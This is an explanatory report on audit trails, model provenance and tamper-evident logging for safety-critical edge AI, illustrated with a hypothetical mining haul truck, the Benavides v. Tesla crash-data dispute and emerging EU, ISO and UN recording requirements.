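# Model provenance, input-output logging and verifiable inference in safety-critical edge AI

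## What an AI audit trail has to establish

An AI audit trail is the stored evidence of what an AI system did and where its model came from. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes it as "a traceable log of steps in system operation", which may also cover design and testing, and gives the flight data recorder of commercial aircraft as a precedent. The trail consists of model provenance and an inference log. Model provenance is the documented origin and history of a model, from training and testing to the exact file on a device. The inference log records which model ran, when, on what input and with what output.

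Both halves are harder to keep on an edge device, which runs its model locally, near its sensors, instead of in a data centre. Cars, medical monitors, drones and industrial machines increasingly work this way, often with a poor network connection or none. In a data centre, every input and output passes through equipment that the operator controls and can copy from. After an accident with an edge device, the only record may be inside the damaged machine.

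A hypothetical haul truck in an open-pit mine carries a camera and a small computer that runs an obstacle detector. The detector is a neural network that gives each camera frame a score between 0 and 1 for an obstacle in the truck's path. If the score is above a set threshold, a separate controller applies the brakes. The detector makes 30 inferences a second (an inference is one run of the model on one input), or about 2.6 million a day if the truck works around the clock. The truck reaches a network for ten minutes a day, when it parks by the workshop. For the rest of the day, nobody outside the truck can copy or check anything its computer writes.

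### The uses of a trail in safety assurance

Safety engineers write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a machine like this is safe enough for a stated job in a stated place. An audit trail supports that argument at three points.

An audit trail has to tie test results to the machine in the field. Suppose a manufacturer tested version 12 of a truck's obstacle detector on 10,000 staged obstacles and it missed three. That result applies to a truck only if the truck runs version 12. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building assurance cases, calls for two claims: that the component still meets its safety requirements once engineers have built it into the whole system, and that it continues to meet them throughout operation. The first claim is not trivial, because one trained model may turn into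 many, as *TinyMLOps* (2022), an overview of the practical problems of running models on small devices, points out. Engineers may cut the precision of the model's numbers from 32 bits to 8 or fewer to suit a particular chip, or load a lighter variant when the battery runs low. Each variant trades accuracy against resource use differently, so a test report on one is weak evidence about another.

After a collision, investigators use the trail to reconstruct events. Robotics researchers have studied what this requires under the name "ethical black box". *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposed that every robot continuously record its sensor inputs, actuator outputs, relevant internal status and the high-level decisions of its AI. For Pepper, a social robot that responds to speech, the record would ideally include both the raw microphone audio and the speech recogniser's text. With the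 text alone, investigators could not tell whether the microphone or the recogniser was at fault. The equivalent pair on the truck is the camera frame and the detector's score.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) develops the idea into a draft open standard that covers near misses as well as accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb et al., 2024) describes a trial of the approach on a staged accident. Volunteers played the wearer, the witnesses and the investigators. The investigators compared the logged data with the testimony and asked what had happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. A staged accident can test how an investigation is run, but it doesn't show whether a recorder and its data would survive a real accident.

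The third use is monitoring in service, which can give warning before anyone is hurt. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) lists four things to watch: the model's inputs, its environment, its internals and its outputs. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the purpose is to check that assumptions from the design stage stay valid over the system's life. If the truck's detector learned from dry-season footage, its scores may fall for weeks once the rains put mud on the lens. Somebody has to notice the drop and know which model is affected. *AI/ML Model Cards in Edge AI Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) describes Patra, a system that links each running copy of a model to its model card, the document that describes the model, and collects accuracy and latency data from edge devices as they work. Patra streams these data continuously,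 whereas the truck would have to store them and send them during its ten minutes of connectivity.

These uses require quite different records. Linking test results to the model running in the field requires a reliable identity for the model at each start-up and update, and little else. An investigation needs a nearly complete record, though often of only a few seconds. Monitoring can use summaries, but they have to cover months of operation across a fleet. *TinyMLOps* suggests that the device compute such summaries locally and send them when it has a connection. Sending the raw data to a central server would give up privacy, which is one of the main reasons for running models at the edge.

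### Six separate claims

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a common baseline for audit trails, which should be automatic, tamper-evident, and complete enough to reconstruct a system's decisions. They write about AI agents, software that takes actions on a user's behalf, but the baseline would also suit the truck. *AuditWeave* (2026), on AI-assisted work in auditing, finance and healthcare, splits the problem into what evidence led to a conclusion and whether the record of it is intact.

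That division is still too coarse for a machine with a camera and brakes. The statement "the log is right" combines six claims, and on the truck any one of them can be false while the other five are true.

1. The model named in the record is the one that ran. An update from version 11 to version 12 breaks off halfway, after the updater has changed the version label but before it has replaced the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Version 11 then runs flawlessly on real frames, and every record names version 12.

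2. The input came from the real sensor at that time. The camera's software hangs and hands the detector the same frame for four seconds, 120 times over. The right model computes the right score for a stretch of empty road that the truck, at 36 kilometres an hour, left up to 40 metres behind.

3. The computation was correct. An overheated chip corrupts a few bits in the middle of the calculation, and a parked pickup scores 0.12 where the same model and frame should give 0.91. The log stores 0.12 and the brake controller acts on 0.12.

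4. The output in the record is the output that the machine acted on. The detector puts out 0.91 and the log stores 0.91, but the message to the brake controller gets lost on the way and the controller carries on with the previous score.

5. No record is missing. The 90 records from the three seconds before a collision are gone. The millions that remain are all true.

6. The time is right. The truck's clock runs two seconds slow. The records are complete, in order and otherwise accurate, but beside the log of another vehicle the detection appears to have come two seconds, or 20 metres of road, earlier than it did.

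Tampering need not be listed as a separate claim, because editing a finished record undermines whichever claim the edited field supported. A log can meet the baseline that Bengio and colleagues describe and still fail to establish the second, third or fourth claim. For example, the frozen camera produces an automatic, complete and unaltered series of records, but they describe a road that is no longer in front of it.

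Strong evidence for one claim may be no evidence for another. *TinyMLOps* considers a phone that runs face recognition to authorise a payment. Because the user might alter the model or its prediction, the survey discusses mathematical proofs that a result came from the unmodified model. Such a proof establishes the first and third claims. However, as the survey notes, the user may still have fed the model a forged picture, and the proof would still be valid.

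### Three sources of false records

Faults and power loss are the most common causes of lost or damaged records. Because they aren't deliberate, engineers can estimate how often they occur and plan for them with duplicate storage and backup power. However, the impact that makes a record valuable can also cut the power before the computer has saved it, a problem well known from crash investigations.

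Malware or a human intruder is a harder case, because an attacker chooses which records to change. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes the limits of any defence. Once an attacker controls the machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants, so only earlier entries are worth protecting. Cryptography cannot prevent the deletion of those entries, but it can guarantee that someone detects the deletion, provided that the machine eventually contacts a trusted computer. If a fast, reliable connection were always available, the machine could avoid the problem by sending off each entry as it arose. The truck makes contact only once a day, so an intruder who gets in an hour afterwards has nearly 23 hours before anyone outside could notice. The intruder may also want to read the logs, since they hold sensitive inputs. Bengio and colleagues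 cite Google's guidance that logs are a target for attack and need their own protection.

The last source is an owner or manufacturer with an interest in the outcome. After a collision at the mine, the manufacturer would benefit from a log showing that the detector raised the alarm and the operator had disabled the brakes, while the operator would benefit from a log showing the opposite. Either may have had full control of the machine since long before the accident.

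Lorry tachographs show that this worry is practical. European road inspectors rely on these devices to record driving and rest times, but a vehicle's driver and owner may both gain from a false reading. The trade news site trans.info describes a check in the Spanish province of A Coruña, where officers saw a lorry moving while its tachograph recorded rest. They found a magnet on the pulse generator near the gearbox. In a French case that trans.info also covers, a lorry had travelled 634 kilometres but its tachograph had recorded only 301. The European Labour Authority's *inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* mentions a "complex technical manipulation device" that German inspectors discovered on another lorry. These single cases don't show how common tampering is, and none of the recorders involved AI. In the Spanish case, though, the recorder itself seems to have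 worked. Somebody had deceived the sensor, so searching the stored data for later edits would presumably have revealed nothing. The truck's equivalent is a photograph of an empty road placed in front of the lens. The frame still comes from the genuine camera at the stated time, so even the second claim holds on a literal reading.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and protected hardware

Four tools recur in nearly every proposal for making such records trustworthy. The first is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file or record. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the input makes the output unrecognizable, and nobody has yet found two inputs with the same output. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a detector of many megabytes. On its own, however, a hash stored beside a record reveals only accidental changes, because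 anyone who edits the record can compute a new hash.

A digital signature closes that gap against outsiders. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to turn the hash of a record into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. An intruder without the secret key can alter a record but cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version.

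Signing achieves very little against an interested party. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved these bytes, but not that the bytes are true or when they were signed. If the manufacturer holds the truck's key, it can change 0.12 to 0.91 a week after the collision and sign again, and the second signature will be as valid as the first. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, call such logs "self-certifying" because the organisation that produces the log also controls the system that could modify it. Schneier and Kelsey's method, in which the machine derives a new key after every entry and destroys the old one, covers some of these cases, and they mention a person in control of a machine who wants to "rewrite history". But the method assumes that the machine destroys its old keys, and a manufacturer that designed the logger could have kept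 a copy of the first key, from which all the later keys can be derived.

A commitment stops the signer from later changing a record. The signer picks a random number $r$, computes $c = H(x, r)$ from the data $x$ with a hash function $H$, and publishes $c$. Nobody can work out $x$ from $c$, and the signer cannot later produce a different $x$ that fits. If the truck uses its ten minutes of daily contact to send a mine inspectorate a commitment to the day's log, the manufacturer can no longer substitute another version of that log. However, up to 23 hours and 50 minutes of records can still be changed before each contact, and the commitment also fixes any false entries already in the log.

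One way to protect the signing key is to keep it in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone, that shields code and keys from all other software on the device. If the truck's key is generated there and never leaves, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can sign a second version of the log away from the truck. Vinjam and Narukulla propose a similar scheme for computers that run language models, in which a Trusted Platform Module, a dedicated security chip, signs the records. Each record contains the time; hashes of the query, response and model; the device's identity; the numerical precision; and the version of the inference software. Both are independent researchers, and Vinjam has patents pending on several components of their architecture.

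A chip of this kind signs whatever the software gives it, even if it is false. In their scheme, the verifier, the party that checks the record, therefore also compares the chip's measurements of the device's software with a list of approved versions. On the truck, the manufacturer would still have written the approved software, so the check would rely on trusting the manufacturer unless someone independent had examined that software. The camera would also be outside the protected area. *TinyMLOps* adds that the cheapest edge devices often lack such hardware, and that isolation slows the model down on devices that have it.

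### What a perfect trail leaves open

Suppose all six claims are beyond dispute. Version 12 received a genuine frame at 14:03:07, correctly computed a score of 0.12, and passed it to the controller, which did not apply the brakes. The truck then hit a parked pickup. The trail establishes that the model missed the pickup, but not whether a detector that misses a pickup in that light should have been used in the mine, or whether the threshold was appropriate. Those questions depend on the safety requirements, the test results and the conditions that the tests covered, which is why *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* places audit trails inside a larger assurance case. Similarly, a year of correct braking doesn't establish that a truck's detector is sound, because the truck may never have encountered a pickup at dusk.

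## What accident investigations show about missing and recovered records

Benavides v. Tesla is a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Within minutes of the crash, there was a record of what the car's software had detected, but the victims' side took five and a half years to get it. The two sides fought over whether the record existed, who had it, and why Tesla had failed to produce it. Nobody has shown that anyone falsified it.

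### Two copies of one file

George McGee was driving in Key Largo on the evening of 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

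*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla normally receives data after a crash. The car's computer packs the data into one archive file, called a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla over the air. Tesla's system indexes the snapshot under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks it and spreads the contents across servers, labeled with a second identifier, the trip ID. Tesla can use these files to produce an "augmented video", which shows what the car's systems detected and commanded.

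In the Key Largo crash, the car successfully uploaded its file to Tesla. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, puts the crash at 9:14 p.m. Florida time. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which quotes the trial transcripts, reports that Tesla's servers had held the file since 9:16 p.m. Florida time (18:16 Pacific), two minutes after the crash. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas routinely did. Unlinking a file removes its directory entry and frees the space for reuse, but the contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them.

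The main danger for the haul truck in the mine was that the only record would be inside the wreck. The Model S avoided that danger by sending a copy over its mobile connection almost at once, but the only easily readable copy then belonged to the company that might be liable for the crash. The police soon removed the computer containing the other copy from the car, but they had no means of reading it.

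### The search for the snapshot

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol led the police investigation. In testimony quoted by Electrek, he said he asked a Tesla lawyer in May 2019 whether he needed a subpoena for the crash data, and the lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to put in it. Riso received call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system, and a copy of the owner's manual, but no Autopilot data. Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla in this article, concludes that the lawyer worded the letter to keep the snapshot out. The quoted testimony is compatible with this conclusion but doesn't prove it.

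In June, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, the media control unit, which runs the central screen, and the Autopilot control unit. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him that it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. A computer writes to its own storage when it starts. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that starting the unit launches automatic processes, which can include software updates. Any of these processes could have overwritten the unlinked snapshot.

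Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021, and starting in May 2023 the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It told the court it had searched for the snapshot under the computer's ID and the trip ID, found nothing under either, and concluded that the car never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had no data beyond what it had already produced.

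In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Both sides inspected them on 30 October. Tesla extracted more log data from the media unit but still produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the entire snapshot and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

A hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, did much of that recovery. When Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, he objected strongly, for the same reason as Moore. He worked instead from a forensic copy of the unit's storage and found the key data within minutes. According to Electrek, Moore also found the file's name, its path on Tesla's server and its checksum, made with an older hash function called SHA-1. With these details, the plaintiffs could demand that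 particular file and check that the one Tesla handed over matched the one the car had sent. Electrek dates this stage to the spring of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the court's order of 14 April 2025, because Tesla had already admitted having the data by then.

Tesla took a missing index entry to mean that the car had never sent the file, a mistake any operator of a large archive could make. The entry would also be missing if the indexing had failed or someone had deleted it. The server's confirmation of receipt, which ruled out Tesla's explanation, was in the car. Nobody could check the fifth of the six claims, that no record is missing, because nobody outside Tesla had a list of the records that ought to exist. If the car had also sent the snapshot's hash to an outside party (anchoring), the plaintiffs could have shown from the start that there was a file to look for, but they would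 still have needed Tesla or the car's computer to get its contents.

### Mistake or concealment

The plaintiffs claimed that someone at Tesla had deliberately tried to delete the snapshot from the company's servers, that Tesla had persuaded the police investigator not to request it, and that Tesla had later tried to delete or overwrite the copy in the car. They asked the court for a default judgment, which would have decided the case in their favour without a trial, or at least for a ruling that Autopilot was defective.

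Tesla admitted that it had held the data from the beginning but called its failure to find them a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. It argued that it had searched diligently, that it had never faced such circumstances, and that the plaintiffs had everything they needed well before the trial. It had also offered to pay the costs of the delay. Its lawyer Joel Smith later told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

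Judge Beth Bloom described Tesla's conduct as a "negligent failure" to locate and produce evidence in its possession. She did not find sufficient evidence that it had intended to avoid producing the data, and was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld information or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for obtaining and analysing the snapshot and the video.

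Bloom was deciding whether to grant a default judgment, a narrower question than whether anyone at Tesla had deleted anything. The plaintiffs had to show that Tesla had acted wilfully or in bad faith, that this had harmed their case, and that no milder penalty would be enough. Bloom called the burden of proving bad faith "exceptionally high". The plaintiffs also had trouble showing harm, since they had the data three months before the trial. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) wrote that the court had found "no coverup". That overstates the ruling, since Bloom found insufficient evidence of a coverup.

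Some testimony about the missing data was reported only after that order. Law360 reported that a Tesla software engineer could not explain at the July 2025 trial how Autopilot data about the crash had been permanently deleted. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from an engineer and manager on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Yet the court's order states that Tesla had the snapshot all along, and Tesla's motion claims that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had been neither deleted nor corrupted. These accounts could all be right if somebody deleted the original package while the files unpacked from it survived elsewhere on the servers, but that is a guess. A trustworthy log of who had opened, moved or deleted files on the defendant's own servers could have settled the matter. The archive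 that receives a car's records therefore needs an audit trail too.

### What the recovered file settled

In the augmented video shown to the jury, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 miles an hour, those distances correspond to 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs had also argued, from log data, that the radar detected the parked Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. The software kept planning a path through the place where the couple stood.

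Both sides relied on the video. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and called the data "amazingly helpful". The plaintiffs' lawyer said the data showed that the system failed to warn its driver that the road was ending. An accurate record of the detections is compatible with both arguments, because the two sides disagreed about what Autopilot and its driver should have done.

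Even whether Autopilot was on had no simple answer. A Tesla expert testified that the driver, McGee, had overridden the system and been in control for the last 75 seconds. Tesla added in its motion that his foot was on the accelerator and that the car gave him one audible alert and four visual warnings in that time, including one that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. Electrek reported that, according to the recovered data, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was active, McGee wasn't braking or steering, and the map marked the area as a restricted Autosteer zone. All of this can be true at once because pressing the accelerator can override the automatic braking and leave the steering engaged, so a recorder that stored a single on/off value for Autopilot would have misled the jury with either value.

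In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. The award was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because of the evidence about its handling of the data. It complained that three witnesses had testified about nothing else, and that the court had ruled this evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". According to Fortune (2025), Tesla said the evidence had "led the jury astray" and repeated that its failure to offer the data earlier had been a mistake.

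Bloom rejected the request in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* supports Tesla's appeal. In September, the plaintiffs urged the court to uphold the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla argued that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

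It's unclear how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. An anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact". Tesla's motion cites a press interview in which the plaintiffs' main expert on liability attributed the punitive damages to a cover-up. Neither of them sat on the jury. But if Tesla is right that the snapshot helped its defence, losing track of it hurt the company both because it couldn't use the data for years and because it then had to explain why to a jury.

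### Records that favour the manufacturer

The von Ohain case shows why a manufacturer might want a record that outsiders trust. Hans von Ohain, a Tesla employee, died in Colorado in 2022 when his Model 3 left the road, hit a tree and caught fire. His passenger survived and said a driver-assistance feature had been in use. Tesla says recovered recorder data show Autopilot was off. If that is correct, Autopilot did not steer the car off the road. Without the data, the passenger's memory might have been the main evidence.

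But Tesla is an interested party here, as it was in Florida. Its statement is reliable only if the recorder stored the right status at the right time, no earlier or later entry is missing, and Tesla read the data correctly. An independent examiner could check Tesla's reading with a copy of the data and a description of the format. Checking the other two conditions would require evidence from outside the recorder, such as marks on the road or a second device. After the Florida verdict, a jury may well be less willing to trust the company's reading, even when it is accurate.

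A statement that a system was "off" in a crash also needs to specify when. A system that hands control back one second before impact is off at impact, but it may have steered the car into danger. To account for this, the 2021 crash-reporting order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report a fatal crash if their driver-assistance or automated-driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

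### Crash reports without a software version

NHTSA publishes data from these reports, but companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential business information. In public filings on fatal crashes from 2025 and 2026, the software version and the narrative (a short description of what happened) are redacted, though NHTSA can read both.

Because the published record omits the version, and so doesn't identify the model, the public can't check the first of the six claims, that the model named in the record is the one that ran. The narrative is also missing, so outsiders can't compare the company's account of what the system detected and did with witness statements or police reports. That comparison would be at least a rough check on the second, third and fourth claims. Testing those claims properly would require the underlying sensor data and outputs, because even a full narrative would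 be only a summary by an interested party.

In the Florida case, Tesla asked Bloom to exclude evidence of any other crash that did not involve the same "hardware and software versions of Autopilot", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. Bloom postponed her decision and told the plaintiffs to supply details of every crash they wanted to mention, including any differences between its Autopilot and the one in McGee's car. A plaintiff who had only the redacted public filings could not have identified those differences. A researcher could not use the filings to find out whether an update had made fatal crashes more or less common.

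Companies have reason to object to full publication, since rivals could track how each release performs. A possible compromise is to publish a hash of the installed software instead of its version number. Crashes with the same hash would involve the same software, so outsiders could group them without learning anything else about it. The hash would have to come from the car, though, because one copied from the company's release list would only show what the company believed was installed.

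### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in 2017. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues separates data that identify the robot, such as its manufacturer and serial number, from time-stamped records of what it sensed, did and decided. Recording decisions and movements separately helps with the fourth claim, because an investigator can see whether the machine did what its software had decided. Such a recorder on the Model S could have stored the status of the steering, braking and accelerator separately, with the time of every change.

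A published format would also have removed one of the obstacles in Florida. Riso had the right computer two months after the crash but depended on Tesla to read it. With an open standard, a police laboratory could have copied the storage and decoded the data itself. Recorder rules for automated vehicles now prescribe some of the contents, but investigators also need lawful access that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's cooperation. According to greentheonly, access has become harder since 2019. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla is tightening its controls on crash data and that he couldn't extract the data if the same accident happened today. Removing such controls would be a poor solution, because those that keep out hackers also make it harder for owners to forge records.

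In the staged exoskeleton accident, volunteer investigators practised comparing testimony with logged data. The same comparison mattered in the Florida lawsuit, where the technician's sworn memory of the service-centre visit conflicted with evidence that the unit had transmitted data, and Tesla abandoned the testimony. The exercise offers a procedure for such comparisons and suggests that investigators should interview people as well as download files. It was much easier than a lawsuit, however, because the volunteers had a working recorder and access to its data, and no company had $243 million at stake, as Tesla did in Florida.

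### How far these cases generalise

A dispute over records becomes public only after an unusual series of events. In Florida, the police had kept the computers for five years, nothing had overwritten the unlinked file, and the plaintiffs found one of the few people outside Tesla who could read it. The plaintiffs had also turned down a confidential settlement that they said was worth "a lot of money". Thadani and Siddiqui count at least four other cases that Tesla settled before trial and two that it won. If a company failed to find a snapshot in a case it then settled, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

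Court cases may miss many failures, but they may also make failures look common, because plaintiffs are more likely to fight over data when something has gone wrong with it. Tesla says it has produced similar data in other litigation. Estimating how often records go missing would require the number of serious crashes in which a car created a snapshot, the number of those snapshots that reached the server, and the number the company could still find on request. Benavides v. Tesla is good evidence that a complete record can be useless for years when one party controls it, but a single crash can't show how often this happens.

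## What laws and standards require devices to record

Tesla decided when its cars would create a snapshot like the one sent from Key Largo, what it would contain and how long a copy would stay on board. European and United Nations texts now take some of those decisions away from manufacturers. These texts show what lawmakers demand rather than what devices do, and most of the duties have yet to take effect. The texts differ in what triggers a record, what it must contain, how long someone must keep it, and whether an outsider must be able to detect tampering.

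### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its most detailed requirements, including the record-keeping rules in Article 12, for high-risk systems, which it defines through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification and recruitment. Annex I lists product-safety laws. An AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 12 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

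From then on, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its life. Article 12 defines these events by purpose, as those that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification, help the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to monitor the system after sale, or help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to monitor its operation. It doesn't list concrete triggers such as a collision or a braking command. If Article 12 applied to the haul truck's detector, the manufacturer could log every score, only scores above the braking threshold, or only faults, and defend any of these choices as sufficient. Even the update from version 11 to version 12 is not expressly a logging event, because a change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. But anyone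 monitoring the detector could hardly do so without a record of its updates.

Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that searches a database for passing faces. The log must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These requirements would be a poor model for a safety log because the only inputs they cover are those that produced a match. A truck that stored only the frames in which its detector found an obstacle would have no frame of the pickup that scored 0.12, the one investigators would most want to see.

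Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Each party must keep only the logs under its control. The truck's log is on the mine's computer, perhaps in a format that only the manufacturer can read, so each could claim that the other controls it.

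For a device that makes 2.6 million inferences a day, six months of records at 100 bytes each would take about 47 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The camera frames, at 100 kilobytes each, would take about 47 terabytes. Article 12 doesn't require keeping either in full. Six months is also short compared with how long litigation takes. The family in Benavides v. Tesla sued two years after the crash, and the plaintiffs began requesting the crash data two years after that. By then, a company that kept its logs for only the minimum six months would have deleted them, unless a separate duty to preserve evidence applied.

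Article 12 doesn't require deleted or altered entries to be detectable. The Act's cybersecurity provision, Article 15, calls for systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might read that as covering an intruder who edits the log. That reading would be hard to extend to a provider or deployer editing its own log, since neither is an unauthorised third party.

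### Products that fall under sector law

Annex I has two sections, and Article 12 applies directly only to products in Section A. In the Act's 2024 text, Section A included medical devices and machinery. An AI component in a patient monitor would come under Article 12 if the monitor needed an outside assessment. Section B included cars, lorries, tractors, trains, marine equipment and aircraft, including drones. For these products, the European Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under each sector's laws.

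Automated vehicles already have such rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval for fully automated vehicles. In type approval, an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. The haul truck never uses a public road, so it would probably count as machinery. The EU has amended the Act since 2024, so the truck's manufacturer would have to check where machinery now appears in the annex.

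### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification, which prEN 18229-1 ties to the Act. Once the EU has formally accepted the European standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

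Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026. Smith reported that day that the ISO text had reached its last draft, while the European text was at the earlier enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. DIN, the German standards institute, already lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the German version as a final draft.

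The German engineering association VDE summarised the 2025 drafts clause by clause in *EU AI Act* (2025). According to this summary, the ISO draft has three kinds of logging trigger: routine operation, automated monitoring such as performance checks, and human intervention. A record contains the time, the component's identifier and, where privacy permits, the user's identity. Error records also contain the error code, the severity, and the system's recovery steps, such as retries and fallbacks.

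Most of that detail concerns failures that the software detects. A parked pickup that scores 0.12 produces no error code, because the truck's software treats the road as empty. Only a log of routine operation would record the miss, and the provider largely decides how much of that operation to log. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes the ISO text as designed for use with a risk management system, and prEN 18229-1 also relies on risk management to identify the events worth logging. A provider may therefore not log the evidence of a failure it hasn't foreseen.

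The ISO draft asks for long-term retention only of logs that serve a regulatory or legal purpose, and these logs need persistent storage and secure backups. The truck could back up these logs outside the machine only during its ten minutes of daily contact. The draft also calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. Third parties may access logs only if they have permission and can guarantee the logs' confidentiality, integrity and availability.

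The third-party rule makes the recipient responsible for the log's integrity, but the recipient may be unable to check whether the log was intact on arrival. Access rules can keep an intruder from deleting entries, but they don't reveal deletions by someone with permission. The draft also doesn't require a particular format, although an annex offers a sample data structure. A log that followed this standard might not have helped Corporal Riso, who had the right computer in Florida but couldn't read it.

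### The recorder for automated driving

The most specific duties come from two texts on automated driving systems that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement. A global technical regulation, which the document catalogue GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26, is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States. Both cover systems that perform the entire driving task, so they would not have applied to the Model S in Key Largo, whose Autopilot only assists a driver.

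An automated vehicle under these rules must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), written for the British government, the DSSAD stores a time-stamped flag when, for example, the automated system takes or gives up control, asks a person to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a severe fault. A collision or other triggering event also starts a more detailed recording of time-series data. These data include vehicle dynamics and sensor information (GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD guidance document*).

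Cars already carry event data recorders, but these typically record only crashes severe enough to set off the airbags. According to Chen and Hynd, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. They designed the DSSAD's data elements to cover such collisions, the operator's control inputs and system health. The control inputs would have been useful to the jury in Florida. Chen and Hynd also propose comparing the system's intended action with what the vehicle did. This would check the fourth claim, that the recorded output is the one the machine acted on.

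Camera images were a late addition to the compulsory data. An April 2026 correction to the draft regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) made them mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from May shows the same window in a proposed amendment to the global text. The working party revised the amendments again before the June vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mentions changes to the data-recording specifications in the final version but gives no figures, so the window reported here is the one agreed as of spring 2026.

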